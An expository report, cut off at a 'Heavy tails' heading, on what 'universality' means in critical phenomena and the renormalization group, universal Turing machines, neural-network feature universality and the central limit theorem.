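# The meanings of "universality" in physics, mathematics, computation and neural network interpretability

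## How to read a claim of universality

Physicists call the behaviour of fluids and magnets near a critical point universal. Computer scientists call a machine universal if it can run any program. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks call a feature universal if it forms in many different networks.

The meaning of "universality" depends on the field. In physics, it means that many systems behave alike. *Innovations in Statistical Physics* (Kadanoff, 2014) includes magnetic solids and liquid-gas transitions among the systems that do so near their critical points. For a liquid and its vapour, the critical point is the temperature and pressure at which the two become indistinguishable. A magnet has a comparable temperature, above which it loses its magnetism. In computing, universality describes how much one device can compute. Alan Turing wrote in 1936 that one could invent a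 single machine able to compute any computable sequence (reproduced in *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*). In interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do, universality means that the same parts recur in different networks. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a universal feature as one that "reliably forms across different models and tasks".

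In *Idealizations and Analogies*, Rodriguez (2021) traces the ordinary sense of the term, as in "universal gravitation", back to at least the eighteenth century. He dates the technical sense to the early 1970s, when physicists adopted it for the fact that large groups of systems share their critical exponents, the powers with which quantities vanish or diverge near a critical point. The use has since spread. Kadanoff, who did much to introduce the term, expected one day to hear someone describe pop music in terms of universality classes, which in physics are groups of systems with the same critical behaviour. This report does not cover other uses, such as universal properties in category theory and universal jurisdiction in law.

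### Four questions

A claim of universality is hard to assess until four things about it are clear:

1. What may vary?
2. What stays the same?
3. In what limit, or under what conditions, does it stay the same?
4. By what mechanism?

The ideal gas law has simple answers to all four. At high dilution every gas obeys $pV = nRT$, where $p$ is the pressure, $V$ the volume, $n$ the amount of gas, $T$ the absolute temperature and $R$ a constant with one value for all gases. The chemical composition and the mass of the molecules may vary, but the relation among the four quantities stays the same. The condition is dilution, and a strongly compressed gas departs from the law. For the mechanism, physicists derive the law from a model of point-like particles that do not interact. Rodriguez stresses that this derivation depends on what all gases have in common, a huge number of molecules governed by the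 same mechanical laws. If the word "gas" covered several kinds of constituent that obeyed different laws, the explanation would fail.

A claim of universality can correctly identify which systems agree but be wrong about how much they agree. The van der Waals equation, an early description of real fluids, implies that all fluids have the same equation of state once the variables are rescaled. Measurements do not support this, but, as Rodriguez notes, they do support the narrower claim that fluids share the same exponents close to the critical point.

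Mechanism is a separate question because systems can agree for different reasons. Gravity and the electrical force both weaken with the square of the distance. Rodriguez cites the physicist Kenneth Wilson, who completed the theory of critical behaviour in 1971, for contrasting this "trivial" sort of universality with the agreement among critical exponents. *Emergence* (2025), a survey that runs from physics to sociology, also lists several separate dimensions of universality: many systems may show the same phenomenon, different phenomena may have essentially the same mechanism, and a property may be independent of many details of the parts. Superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance at low temperature, occurs in metals with very different crystal structures and chemical compositions. This observation establishes what varies and what stays the same, but explaining why requires a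 theory.

### Sameness and coverage

The sentences from physics and computing also differ in logical form. The one from physics is a sameness claim:

*For all systems $s$ and $s'$ in the class $C$, $Q(s) = Q(s')$.*

Here $Q$ is something one can measure or calculate for each system, such as a critical exponent. The sentence from computing is a coverage claim:

*There is a machine $u$ such that, for every target machine $t$, there is a program $p$ with $u(p, c) = t(c)$ for every input $c$.*

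Gonda and De les Coves (2024), in *An Invitation to Universality in Physics, Computer Science, and Beyond*, set out the condition for Turing machines, the idealised computers of Turing's paper. A machine $u$ is universal if, for every target machine $t$, there is a program $p$ such that, for every input, $u$ returns whatever $t$ would return. The machine $u$ receives a single string encoding both $p$ and the input, while $t$ receives the input alone. The order of the quantifiers matters because it requires the same $u$ to work for every target and allows $p$ to depend on the target but not on the input. If $p$ could change with the input, one could write the answer into it each time, and a machine that only printed $p$ would meet the condition wherever $t$ has an output.

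A coverage claim can also concern a class instead of a single machine, meaning that for every target, some member of the class reproduces it, either exactly or as closely as one likes. Theorems that neural networks can approximate any continuous function take this form. Coverage by a class is sometimes trivial. For example, the set of all Turing machines covers every Turing machine, since each one reproduces itself. Gonda and De les Coves call this the trivial simulator, and they order universal simulators by parsimony, with the single universal machine strictly above the trivial case. A coverage claim is therefore informative to the extent that the machine or class is small or simple compared with what it covers. They also prove that a finite collection of spin systems (sets of interacting elements, with an energy for each joint configuration) is too small to reproduce all the others, because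 it has some maximum number of energy levels and one can always construct a target with more.

The four questions apply to both forms but have different answers. In a sameness claim, $Q$ remains the same across different systems, while in a coverage claim, one fixed machine can produce all the target behaviours as its program varies. Support for one form of claim therefore does not carry over to the other. For example, showing that a class of networks can reproduce every function in a large set does not give us reason to expect two trained members of the class to resemble each other, because they could have learned very different functions from that set.

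Physics has coverage claims too, so the field a sentence comes from does not settle its form. The Ising model is a grid of elements called spins, each with the value $+1$ or $-1$. In the two-dimensional version with fields, the total energy is the sum of a term $h_i z_i$ for each spin $z_i$ and a term $K_{ij} z_i z_j$ for each pair of neighbours, where $h_i$ is the local field and $K_{ij}$ is the strength of the interaction. Both may vary across the grid. De las Cuevas and Cubitt (2014), in *Simple universal models capture all classical spin physics*, proved that a suitable choice of these numbers makes the low-energy part of the model reproduce the energy levels, corresponding configurations and partition function of any other classical spin model. The partition function determines all equilibrium thermodynamic properties. The number of spins needed grows at most polynomially. They compare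 the result to a universal Turing machine, with the strengths and fields as the program.

The same Ising model, with one interaction strength for all neighbouring pairs, is the physicists' standard example of a member of a universality class. De las Cuevas and Cubitt explain that coarse-graining, which discards fine detail, sorts spin models into different universality classes, while fine-graining, which adds detail, turns every one of them into a special case of the universal model. The two senses of universality differ even over the number of spatial dimensions, which is one of the few properties that decide a system's critical exponents. A two-dimensional Ising model with freely chosen interaction strengths can still simulate a three-dimensional system in full.

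### Inside a neural network

Neural networks attract claims of both forms, and to tell them apart one needs some vocabulary. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. It computes in layers. The input, for example the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, enters the first layer, and every later layer works on the output of earlier ones. The units of a layer are its neurons. In the simplest case a neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero:

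$$a = \max(0,\; w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_k x_k + b).$$

The result $a$ is the neuron's activation, and $b$ is another adjustable number. If a neuron has weights 1 and $-1$ and $b = 0$, its activation is 3 on the inputs 5 and 2, and 0 on the inputs 2 and 5. The activation is the amount by which the first input exceeds the second, or 0 if it doesn't. The weights stay fixed after training, while activations change with every input.

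Training is the process that sets the weights. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what goes into it: an architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections), a dataset, a task in the form of a score $\mathcal{L}$ that is lower for better performance, and a learning rule. A typical rule changes all the weights $\theta$ by a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest,

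$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)}),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The process has to start somewhere, and it usually starts from random weights. The seed is the number that fixes these and the other random choices of a training run, so two runs with different seeds can share architecture, data, task and rule and still end with different weights. People choose all these ingredients, but they do not choose what the network learns from them, a point that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give as the reason why interpretability is needed at all.

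A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve or a dog's ear. Olah and colleagues define it as a single number computed from the input. In their account, it usually corresponds to a direction in a layer, meaning a weighted combination $v_1 a_1 + v_2 a_2 + \dots$ of that layer's activations. Sometimes the direction is a single neuron, but often it cannot be, because a neuron may respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah and colleagues studied most closely, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

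A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. For example, InceptionV1 contains a neuron that detects cars. Its incoming weights make it respond to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. The window, wheel and car features and the weights between them form a circuit, which shows roughly how the network recognises a car.

### Feature universality as a sameness claim

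Feature universality is the hypothesis that analogous features and circuits form in separately trained networks. Olah and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as the last of three claims they called speculative. It has the form of a sameness claim in which the systems are networks, but $Q$ is a collection of internal parts, whereas in physics it would be a number that describes the whole system.

This difference affects what can count as evidence. The gas law holds whatever the molecules are, so it reveals little about them. *Emergence* warns against taking agreement with large-scale measurements as proof of a microscopic theory, since two different microscopic descriptions can lead to exactly the same equation of state and specific heat. Similarly, two neural networks may label photographs equally well using different features, so matching behaviour does not establish feature universality. That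 requires looking inside both networks and comparing their parts.

The hypothesis that trained neural networks in general share features rests on observation rather than on a proof like the one showing that a universal Turing machine can simulate every other Turing machine. Olah and colleagues described their own evidence as anecdotal. The hypothesis is open to counterexamples, and to disputes over whether a counterexample is genuine. For example, earlier work reported entirely disjoint circuits in networks trained on the same arithmetic data, but *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues from its own measurements that the networks share a common geometry.

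The scope of the universality hypothesis depends on what is allowed to vary. In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote of recurrence "across models and tasks". The 2025 paper on arithmetic restates the idea more narrowly, for similar networks trained on similar data. The narrowest version varies only the random seed, while the broadest also includes living brains. On the broadest version, *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that shared representations exist but holds that systematic differences between perceptual systems contradict strong claims of universality. A result for one of these classes does not automatically apply to another. The 2020 claim also specifies no limit in which the agreement should become exact, whereas the physicists' account of critical exponents takes the system to infinite size.

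*What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of two models of program code on two languages, argues that "are circuits universal?" combines three questions: which concepts get circuits, where in the network the processing happens, and how the circuits build up over the layers. The same concepts had circuits in both models, but the location and build-up differed. A comparison of only two models cannot show which difference between the training runs was responsible, but separating the three questions is useful whatever the cause.

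Whether features count as "analogous" also depends on how they are compared. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which works with small language models, argues that the hypothesis lacks an operational specification and proposes one. Under its criterion, two networks trained from different random seeds have learned the same features if some rotation of one network's activation space aligns its feature directions with the other's. Any single direction can be rotated onto any other, so the test is meaningful only because one rotation must align the whole set at once while preserving the angles between the features. By this standard, two networks can share features even if their weights look unrelated when compared number by number. Requiring the raw directions to match would lead to the opposite conclusion about the same networks.

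The remaining question is what mechanism produces the agreement. According to *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, many researchers attribute it to networks and brains capturing a shared statistical model of reality. This would be a reason to expect some overlap between separately trained systems, but it does not determine which features must recur or how closely they must match.

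## Fluids and magnets at the critical point

When a sealed vessel of liquid and vapour warms, the liquid expands and the vapour becomes denser, until at the critical temperature $T_c$ the two densities are equal. In 1945 the chemist E. A. Guggenheim compared this process in different substances. He used measured densities for eight of them according to *Gas-Liquid Phase Transition in Statistical Mechanics*, or seven by the count of Kadanoff (2010), in *Theories of Matter*. He divided every density by the substance's density at its critical point and every temperature by its $T_c$. With a bar over the divided quantities, the liquid density $\bar\rho_l$ and vapour density $\bar\rho_g$ followed nearly the same curve in all the substances. *Law of corresponding states*, a page of lecture notes, gives his formulas:

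$$\tfrac12(\bar\rho_l+\bar\rho_g)\approx 1+\tfrac34(1-\bar T),\qquad \bar\rho_l-\bar\rho_g\approx\tfrac72(1-\bar T)^{1/3}.$$

The important number is the power 1/3. At 1% below $T_c$, the second formula gives a density difference of about 0.75 times the critical density. The van der Waals equation gives 0.40, because near the critical point it reduces to $4(1-\bar T)^{1/2}$. Changing the factor 4 could make the two formulas agree at one temperature below $T_c$, but not at others, because the powers differ. When the temperature is ten times closer to $T_c$, the density difference shrinks by a factor of 2.2 under the power 1/3 and by 3.2 under the power 1/2.

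The density difference is an order parameter, a quantity that measures how much the phases below the critical point differ and vanishes at that point. For a fluid, the order parameter is the density minus its critical value, which is positive in the liquid and negative in the vapour, and for a magnet it is the magnetization. Just below the critical temperature $T_c$, the order parameter varies as $|t|^\beta$, where $t=(T-T_c)/T_c$ and $\beta$ is its critical exponent. The correlation length $\xi$, the distance over which fluctuations are correlated, grows as $|t|^{-\nu}$, where $\nu$ is a second critical exponent. In a fluid, $\xi$ is usually about the range of the forces between molecules, but near the critical point it becomes so large that the fluctuations scatter light and a clear fluid turns milky.

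The van der Waals equation is a mean-field theory, which replaces the varying influence of a particle's neighbours with their average influence. Mean-field theories of magnets give the same exponents, $\beta=\nu=1/2$, in any number of dimensions. In 1937 Lev Landau put these theories into one general form, in which the behaviour near the critical point depends only on the symmetry of the order parameter. Mean-field theory therefore already implied a form of universality, but with the wrong exponents. It fails because fluctuations near the critical point can outweigh the average. Kadanoff reports that this happens in four dimensions or fewer for the simplest Ising model. Lars Onsager and C. N. Yang's exact results for the two-dimensional Ising model, $\beta=1/8$ and $\nu=1$, also contradicted the mean-field values.

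### The fluid and the magnet

The Ising model of a magnet becomes a crude model of a gas if an up spin stands for an occupied cell of space and a down spin for an empty one. Tsung-Dao Lee and Yang proved this equivalence in 1952. But a real fluid has no grid, so the equivalence only suggests that its exponents should match those of the three-dimensional Ising model.

Nobody has solved the three-dimensional Ising model exactly, but its exponents are now known to at least six decimal places. Chang, Dommes and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor*, found $\nu=0.62997097(12)$ and $\eta=0.036297612(48)$, where the digits in brackets give the uncertainty in the last places. The exponent $\eta$ describes how correlations weaken with distance at the critical point. Their method, the conformal bootstrap, starts from consistency conditions that a scale-invariant theory must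 meet and rules out values that violate them, without simulating a magnet. The remaining region of allowed values was about 50 times smaller than the best earlier one. The review *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* gives the relation $\beta=\nu(1+\eta)/2$, so $\beta\approx0.3264$.

Guggenheim's 1/3 is close to this, but for decades better data on fluids seemed to make the agreement worse. Levelt Sengers, Hocken and Sengers, in *Critical-point universality and fluids*, told the story in 1977. Benjamin Widom had proposed in 1965 that magnetization, temperature and magnetic field near the critical point are related by a formula with fewer free variables than one would expect:

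$$M=h^{1/\delta}\,g\!\left(\frac{h^{1/\delta}}{|t|^{\beta}}\right).$$

Here $M$ is the magnetization, $h$ the field, $\delta$ the exponent that relates the two at $T_c$, and $g$ a function to be found by experiment. Plotting $M/h^{1/\delta}$ against $h^{1/\delta}/|t|^\beta$ should put measurements taken at many temperatures and fields on one curve. Physicists call this data collapse. For fluids, differences in density and chemical potential (the energy cost of adding a molecule) replace $M$ and $h$.

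Levelt Sengers and her co-workers collapsed data on helium-3, helium-4, xenon, carbon dioxide and water onto a single curve, with two adjustable constants for each fluid. The data lay within 5% of the critical temperature and 30% of the critical density. The collapse required $\beta=0.35$ and $\delta=4.5$, whereas the Ising values at the time were 0.325 and 4.82. This $\beta$ is closer to 0.346, the value for a different class of magnets. The plot was strong evidence that the fluids behave like one another, but on its face it was evidence that they do not behave like the Ising magnet.

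Levelt Sengers and colleagues concluded that the measurements had not come close enough to the critical point. The simple power law is exact only in the limit $t\to0$. Farther away, one needs correction terms, which *Optical Studies of the coexistence curve of the n-heptane+nitrobenzene mixture* writes for a mixture of two liquids as

$$\Delta\phi=B_0\,t^{\beta}\,(1+B_1t^{\Delta}+\dots),$$

where $\Delta\phi$ is the difference in composition between the two layers, $t$ is now the distance below $T_c$, and the amplitudes $B_0$ and $B_1$ depend on the substance. Suppose that $B_1=1$ and $\Delta=0.5$, which is near the theoretical value. Someone who fits a plain power law to data around $t=0.01$ will then find an exponent of about 0.37, and at $t=0.0001$ about 0.33, although the true exponent is 0.326 throughout.

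Gravity makes measurements closer to the critical point difficult. A fluid near its critical point is so compressible that its own weight makes it denser at the bottom of the vessel, and only a thin layer is at the critical density. Lee Wilcox and David Balzarini developed a method that uses this variation in density, by shining light through the fluid and working out the density at each height from the interference pattern. Robert Hocken and Michael Moldover applied the method to a cell 3 mm thick, inside a thermostat that reproduced temperatures to 20 millionths of a degree. Within 0.01% of the critical temperature, xenon, carbon dioxide and sulphur hexafluoride gave $\beta$ between 0.321 and 0.328, a range that includes the Ising value. A deliberately contaminated sample of sulphur hexafluoride gave the same result. Sandra Greer avoided most of the gravity problem by choosing two liquids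 of almost equal density, isobutyric acid and water. She determined the density of each layer from the current needed to levitate a magnetic buoy in it, and found $\beta=0.328$.

Some disagreement remains. *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* lists two measurements of $\beta$ for the liquid-vapour transition, $0.324\pm0.002$ and $0.341\pm0.002$, which cannot both be right at the critical point. *Long-range correlations in the statistical theory of critical fluid* (2019) doubts that fluids belong with the Ising model, citing many values of $\beta$ from 0.34 to 0.36, one of 0.385 for heptane, and values of 1.10 to 1.18 for $\gamma$, the exponent of the compressibility, where the Ising value is 1.24. These values all differ from the Ising ones in the direction of the mean-field values, $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=1$. When Hocken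 and Moldover took measurements closer to the critical point, both exponents moved towards the Ising values. The discrepancies are therefore what one would expect from data taken too far from the critical point, although only closer measurements on the same fluids could settle each case.

### Averaging and rescaling

The renormalization group (RG) explains why such different systems should have the same exponents. Kadanoff describes the version he introduced in 1966, which divides a grid of spins into square blocks, each $\ell$ spins wide, and replaces each block with one new spin that points the way most of the old ones did. If $\ell=3$, a grid of 81 spins becomes a grid of nine. One then looks for an energy function of the new spins that gives the same large-scale behaviour as the original energy function.

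The second operation is to rescale. The new spins are $\ell$ times farther apart than the old ones, so this larger spacing becomes the unit of length. The grid looks as it did before, but the correlation length, measured in grid spacings, is smaller by a factor of $\ell$. The couplings have also changed; these are the numbers in the energy function that set how strongly spins interact with each other and with a field.

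Kenneth Wilson's advance was to repeat this step indefinitely and keep track of every coupling that could occur. Even if the original spins interact only with their nearest neighbours, the block spins generally interact over longer distances and in larger groups. Each system corresponds to a point in a space with one axis for every possible coupling. The RG step moves the point, and repeated steps trace a path called the RG flow.

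In most systems the correlation length is finite, and each renormalization step divides it by $\ell$ until no correlated fluctuations are left to average. Exactly at the critical temperature, the correlation length is infinite and remains infinite when divided by $\ell$. The couplings can then settle at a critical fixed point, a set of values that further steps leave unchanged. The theory describes infinite systems because only they can have an infinite correlation length. A real sample is finite, so its transition is slightly rounded, but it contains so many molecules that the rounding is usually too small to see.

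Near the fixed point the step is approximately linear, and one can find combinations of couplings that it simply multiplies:

$$s'=\ell^{\,y}s,$$

where $s$ is the distance from the fixed point along that combination. If $y$ is positive, the distance grows and the direction is relevant. If $y$ is negative, it shrinks and the direction is irrelevant. (The rare case $y=0$ is marginal, and it can lead to exponents that vary continuously with a coupling.) In the three-dimensional Ising model, temperature has $y\approx1.59$, and the slowest of the irrelevant directions has $y\approx-0.8$. After ten steps with $\ell=2$, a temperature difference has grown about 60,000 times, and a difference in the irrelevant direction has fallen to about 0.4% of its original size.

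The same numbers determine the exponents. Let $y_t$ and $y_h$ belong to temperature and magnetic field, and $d$ be the number of dimensions. The correlation length satisfies $\xi(t)=\ell\,\xi(\ell^{y_t}t)$, which gives $\nu=1/y_t$. The free energy per spin satisfies $f(t,h)=\ell^{-d}f(\ell^{y_t}t,\ell^{y_h}h)$, because each new spin stands for $\ell^d$ old ones. The magnetization is, up to sign, the derivative of $f$ with respect to $h$, so that

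$$M(t)=\ell^{\,y_h-d}\,M(\ell^{y_t}t).$$

Choosing $\ell$ so that $\ell^{y_t}|t|=1$ leaves $M\propto|t|^{(d-y_h)/y_t}$, and hence $\beta=(d-y_h)/y_t$. For the two-dimensional Ising model, $y_t=1$ and $y_h=15/8$, which gives Yang's 1/8.

Two systems that differ only along irrelevant directions approach the same fixed point once their relevant quantities are tuned to zero. They then have the same $y_t$ and $y_h$, and the same exponents. A fluid and an Ising magnet, each at its critical point, are two such systems.

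### The two-dimensional Ising model by hand

An approximate method due to Alexander Migdal and Kadanoff reduces the procedure to one line of algebra. For a square grid without a magnetic field, $K$ is the coupling between neighbouring spins divided by the temperature, so $K$ is large when the magnet is cold. To halve the number of spins in each direction, the method first approximates the grid by removing half of the bonds and doubling the strength of the rest from $K$ to $2K$. The spins to be eliminated then lie between pairs of surviving spins.

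Take one such spin $s$ between neighbours $s_1$ and $s_2$, and add up the statistical weights $e^{2Ks(s_1+s_2)}$ for $s=+1$ and $s=-1$. If the neighbours agree, the sum is $2\cosh 4K$, and if they disagree, it is 2. A direct bond of strength $K'$ between the neighbours would give weights in the ratio $e^{2K'}$. Setting $e^{2K'}=\cosh4K$ gives

$$K'=\tfrac12\ln\cosh 4K.$$

The fixed points are the values with $K'=K$. There are three: $K=0$, where the spins don't interact, $K=\infty$, where they all point the same way, and $K^*\approx0.305$. Repeated steps from $K=0.300$ give 0.297, 0.292, 0.283 and 0.269, and continue towards zero. Repeated steps from 0.310 give 0.314, 0.320, 0.330 and 0.348, and continue towards infinity. The two starting points differ by about 3%, but the first describes a magnet above its critical temperature and the second a magnet below it. *Renormalization group flow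 and fixed-point in tensor network representations* (2024) shows the same flow, with two stable fixed points and an unstable critical point between them.

The slope of the map at $K^*$ is $2\tanh4K^*\approx1.68$, so a small distance from the fixed point grows by this factor while the correlation length halves. The two facts together give

$$\nu=\frac{\ln2}{\ln1.68}\approx1.34.$$

The exact value of $\nu$ is 1, and the exact critical coupling is 0.441, whereas the method gives 0.305. In three dimensions, the same method replaces $4K$ with $8K$ and gives $\nu\approx1.06$, while the correct value is 0.630.

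The large error comes from moving the bonds and from keeping only one coupling, when a correct step would generate others. *Continued functions and critical exponents* (2023) notes that the most primitive version of Kadanoff's scheme gives an unreliable $\nu$ for the two-dimensional Ising model and that later versions systematically improved it. The approximation still correctly gives two stable phases separated by a critical point, with one relevant direction for temperature. It also gives every system that flows to its fixed point the same exponent, but the value is wrong. Mean-field theory also predicted shared exponents with the wrong values. The existence of a universality class and the value of its exponents therefore need separate tests.

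### What fixes the class

All systems that flow to the same fixed point make up a universality class. According to Levelt Sengers and colleagues, the class for static properties depends on the number of dimensions of space, the number of components of the order parameter, and whether the forces are short-range or long-range. The number of components represents the symmetry. In a uniaxial magnet, the magnetization can only point up or down along one axis, so it has one component. In an XY magnet it can point anywhere in a plane and has two components, and in a Heisenberg magnet it can point anywhere in space and has three. The three-dimensional values in the table come from their article, and the exact two-dimensional values come from Onsager's and Yang's work.

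| Class | Components | Example | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | $\nu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean field, any dimension | any | weak, long-range forces | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ising, two dimensions | 1 | the exactly solved model | 0.125 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Ising, three dimensions | 1 | fluids, uniaxial magnets | 0.325 | 1.240 | 0.630 |
| XY, three dimensions | 2 | superfluid helium | 0.346 | 1.316 | 0.669 |
| Heisenberg, three dimensions | 3 | magnets without a preferred direction | 0.365 | 1.387 | 0.705 |

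The arrangement of the grid and the number of values a spin can take do not appear, because they are irrelevant in the technical sense. The asymmetry of real fluids does not appear either. Up and down magnetization are mirror images of each other, while liquid and vapour are not, but J. Hubbard and Peter Schofield showed in 1972 that this difference does not affect the leading behaviour.

Universality predicts that superfluid helium has the same critical exponents as an XY magnet, because its order parameter, a complex number, also has two components. Guenter Ahlers measured $\nu=0.67\pm0.01$ for helium, which agrees with the value of 0.669 in the table. His data at first seemed to show exponents that changed with pressure, which would have contradicted universality. Most of the discrepancy disappeared when he included the corrections that the theory predicts away from the critical point.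 This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a deviation could mean either that the system belongs to a different universality class or that the data were taken too far from the critical point.

Whether a detail matters also depends on the fixed point. A Heisenberg magnet with a slight preference for one axis still behaves like a Heisenberg magnet some way from the critical point. But the preference grows under the RG, and closer to the critical point the magnet changes over to Ising behaviour. A similar puzzle arose with ionic fluids, which are salt-like and have strong electrical forces. They appeared to follow mean-field theory, and physicists argued over whether they were an exception. *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* reports a general consensus that all ionic fluids are Ising-like, but that the temperature range in which this is visible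 may be extremely small.

Systems in the same universality class can still differ in many ways. Each substance has its own critical temperature, which is about 31 °C for carbon dioxide, at 73 atmospheres, and far higher for water. The amplitudes that multiply the power laws also differ, although certain ratios of them are universal. Class membership also depends on which properties are measured. Two systems with the same static exponents can respond to disturbances at different rates, because classes for behaviour in time also depend on conservation laws.

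The word "universality" came slightly later than the idea. Kadanoff contributed to a 1967 review article that grouped phase transitions by class, and he recalls picking up the word from conversations between Alexander Polyakov and Migdal, translated from the Russian. He allows that universality may equally be the product of many people, including Robert Griffiths, who in 1970 examined how critical exponents depend on a model's parameters. By then physicists needed a new word, because the older "principle of corresponding states" referred to whole phase diagrams.

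### Period doubling

Mitchell Feigenbaum found another case in the 1970s that involves neither temperature nor molecules. He studied the sequence produced by starting with a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replacing it with $rx(1-x)$. For values of $r$ a little below 3, the sequence settles on a single number. It begins to alternate between two numbers at $r=3$, then to cycle through four at about 3.4495, eight at 3.5441, sixteen at 3.5644 and thirty-two at 3.5688. The intervals between doublings shrink by successive factors of about 4.75, 4.66 and 4.67, and these factors converge to 4.6692.

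Other functions with one smooth hump, such as $r\sin\pi x$, double at different values of $r$, but the ratio converges to the same number. The explanation is again an RG, though its step acts on a function instead of a set of couplings. One applies the function twice, so that each new step stands for two old ones, and magnifies the region around the top of the hump until it resembles the original. The fixed point is a function $g$ that reproduces itself:

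$$g(x)=-\alpha\,g\big(g(x/\alpha)\big),\qquad \alpha\approx2.5029.$$

Distances along the one relevant direction grow by a factor of 4.6692 at each step. The flatness of the hump's top matters, but the other details of its shape are irrelevant. A hump that falls away as the fourth power of the distance from its peak, instead of the square, belongs to another class, with a ratio of about 7.28. The value of $r$ at which the doubling is complete differs between functions, just as the critical temperature differs between materials. Physicists can similarly treat the bell curve as the fixed point of adding random numbers and rescaling the sum.

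### Does irrelevance explain the sameness?

Philosophers disagree about which part of this account explains the shared behaviour. In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argue that one explains the shared behaviour of a class by showing that the details which distinguish its members are irrelevant. They reject the view that a simple model explains a real system because the two share certain features. A list of common features, such as dimension and symmetry, would not explain why those features are enough and why everything else can vary. For critical exponents, the RG explains both, and the list of common features is a by-product.

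Marc Lange replied in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (2015) that if the Ising model helps explain the behaviour of water because both belong to one class, then water should help explain the behaviour of the Ising model equally well, which nobody thinks it does. He also argues that the proposal risks becoming a version of the view it opposes, since having details that make no difference, or flowing to a certain fixed point, is itself something the systems have in common. Finally, he argues that an explanation from common features can be complete without explaining why the systems share them.

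The Migdal-Kadanoff calculation supports Lange on one point. In one dimension there are no parallel bonds to move, and the recipe becomes $K'=\tfrac12\ln\cosh2K$. This is smaller than $K$ for every finite positive coupling, so the chain of spins always flows to $K=0$ and has no critical point above absolute zero. The number of dimensions is an input to the calculation, and the demonstration that other details are irrelevant holds only among systems with the same number of dimensions, the same symmetry and short-range forces.

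Batterman and Rice can accept this and still say that the list alone was not the explanation. Before the RG, physicists knew from data and series calculations that dimension and symmetry seemed to matter and that the type of grid did not, but they could not derive why. The flow allowed them to derive it, and also to predict how large the deviations should be at a given distance from the critical point, which they could not have done from a list of common features. Lange's objection about direction is harder for Batterman and Rice to answer, because nothing in the flow marks the Ising model as the system that explains and water as the one to be explained.

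## Sums of random numbers and eigenvalues of random matrices

Physicists measured shared critical exponents before they could derive them. For sums of random numbers, mathematicians can prove the corresponding sameness claim. Take independent random numbers $X_1, X_2, \dots$ with a common distribution, and suppose that this distribution has mean $m$ and finite variance $\sigma^2$. The central limit theorem states that the distribution of

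$$Z_n=\frac{X_1+\dots+X_n-nm}{\sigma\sqrt n}$$

approaches the standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, as $n$ grows. The $X_i$ may be coin tosses, waiting times or measurement errors, and the limit is the same.

Cumulants show how this happens. They are a sequence of numbers $\kappa_1,\kappa_2,\dots$ that describe the shape of a distribution. The first two are the mean and the variance. The third, divided by $\sigma^3$, is the skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. The fourth, divided by $\sigma^4$, is the excess kurtosis, which compares the weight of its tails with a Gaussian's. When independent variables add, so do their cumulants, and when a variable shrinks by a factor $c$, its $k$-th cumulant shrinks by $c^k$. For $k\ge2$, the $k$-th cumulant of $Z_n$ is therefore

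$$\frac{n\kappa_k}{(\sigma\sqrt n)^k}=\frac{\kappa_k}{\sigma^k}\,n^{1-k/2}.$$

The variance stays at 1 and all higher cumulants shrink towards zero, their value for a Gaussian. The waiting time for a radioactive decay, for example, has an exponential distribution, with skewness 2 and excess kurtosis 6. For the sum of 16 independent waiting times, the skewness is $2/\sqrt{16}=0.5$ and the excess kurtosis is $6/16=0.375$. This argument assumes that the higher cumulants exist. The central limit theorem holds whenever the variance is finite, but without the higher cumulants the approach to the Gaussian can be much slower.

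### The Gaussian as a fixed point

Jona-Lasinio, in *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory*, turns this into an RG calculation. One step adds two independent copies of a variable and divides the sum by $\sqrt2$, so four steps combine 16 of the original variables. A Gaussian with mean zero is a fixed point because the rescaled sum of two independent copies has the same distribution. Close to the Gaussian, each step multiplies a deviation of order $k$ by $2^{1-k/2}$, which is 0.71 for $k=3$ and 0.5 for $k=4$. Four steps therefore reduce the skewness to a quarter and the excess kurtosis to a sixteenth, as in the example.

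In the terms of the previous section, every deviation with $k>2$ is irrelevant. The variance is marginal because each step leaves it unchanged, and each value of the variance has its own Gaussian fixed point. The mean is relevant because it grows by a factor of $\sqrt2$ at each step, but subtracting it at the start removes it permanently. Nothing else needs adjusting, which is why the bell curve is so common, whereas reaching a critical point requires tuning the temperature.

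Jona-Lasinio illustrates the contrast with a hierarchical model, in which random numbers interact in pairs, the pairs in fours, and so on, and at every level the interaction favours equal signs. A constant $c$ between 1 and 2 sets how the interaction changes from level to level, and $b$ is the inverse of the temperature. If the individual numbers are Gaussian with variance 1, the variance of their sum, divided by $\sqrt n$ as before, tends to

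$$V=\frac{1}{1-2bc/(2-c)}.$$

For $c=1.5$ this is $1/(1-6b)$, which equals 2.5 at $b=0.1$ and 25 at $b=0.16$, and diverges at $b=1/6$. At higher temperatures the sum still has a Gaussian limit, although the numbers are no longer independent. At the critical temperature the central limit theorem fails and a different limit theorem applies. The sum's fluctuations grow as $n^{0.71}$ instead of $n^{0.5}$, so it has a limit only when divided by this larger factor. The new limit is still Gaussian for $c=1.5$, but not for $c$ slightly below $\sqrt2$.

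### Heavy tails

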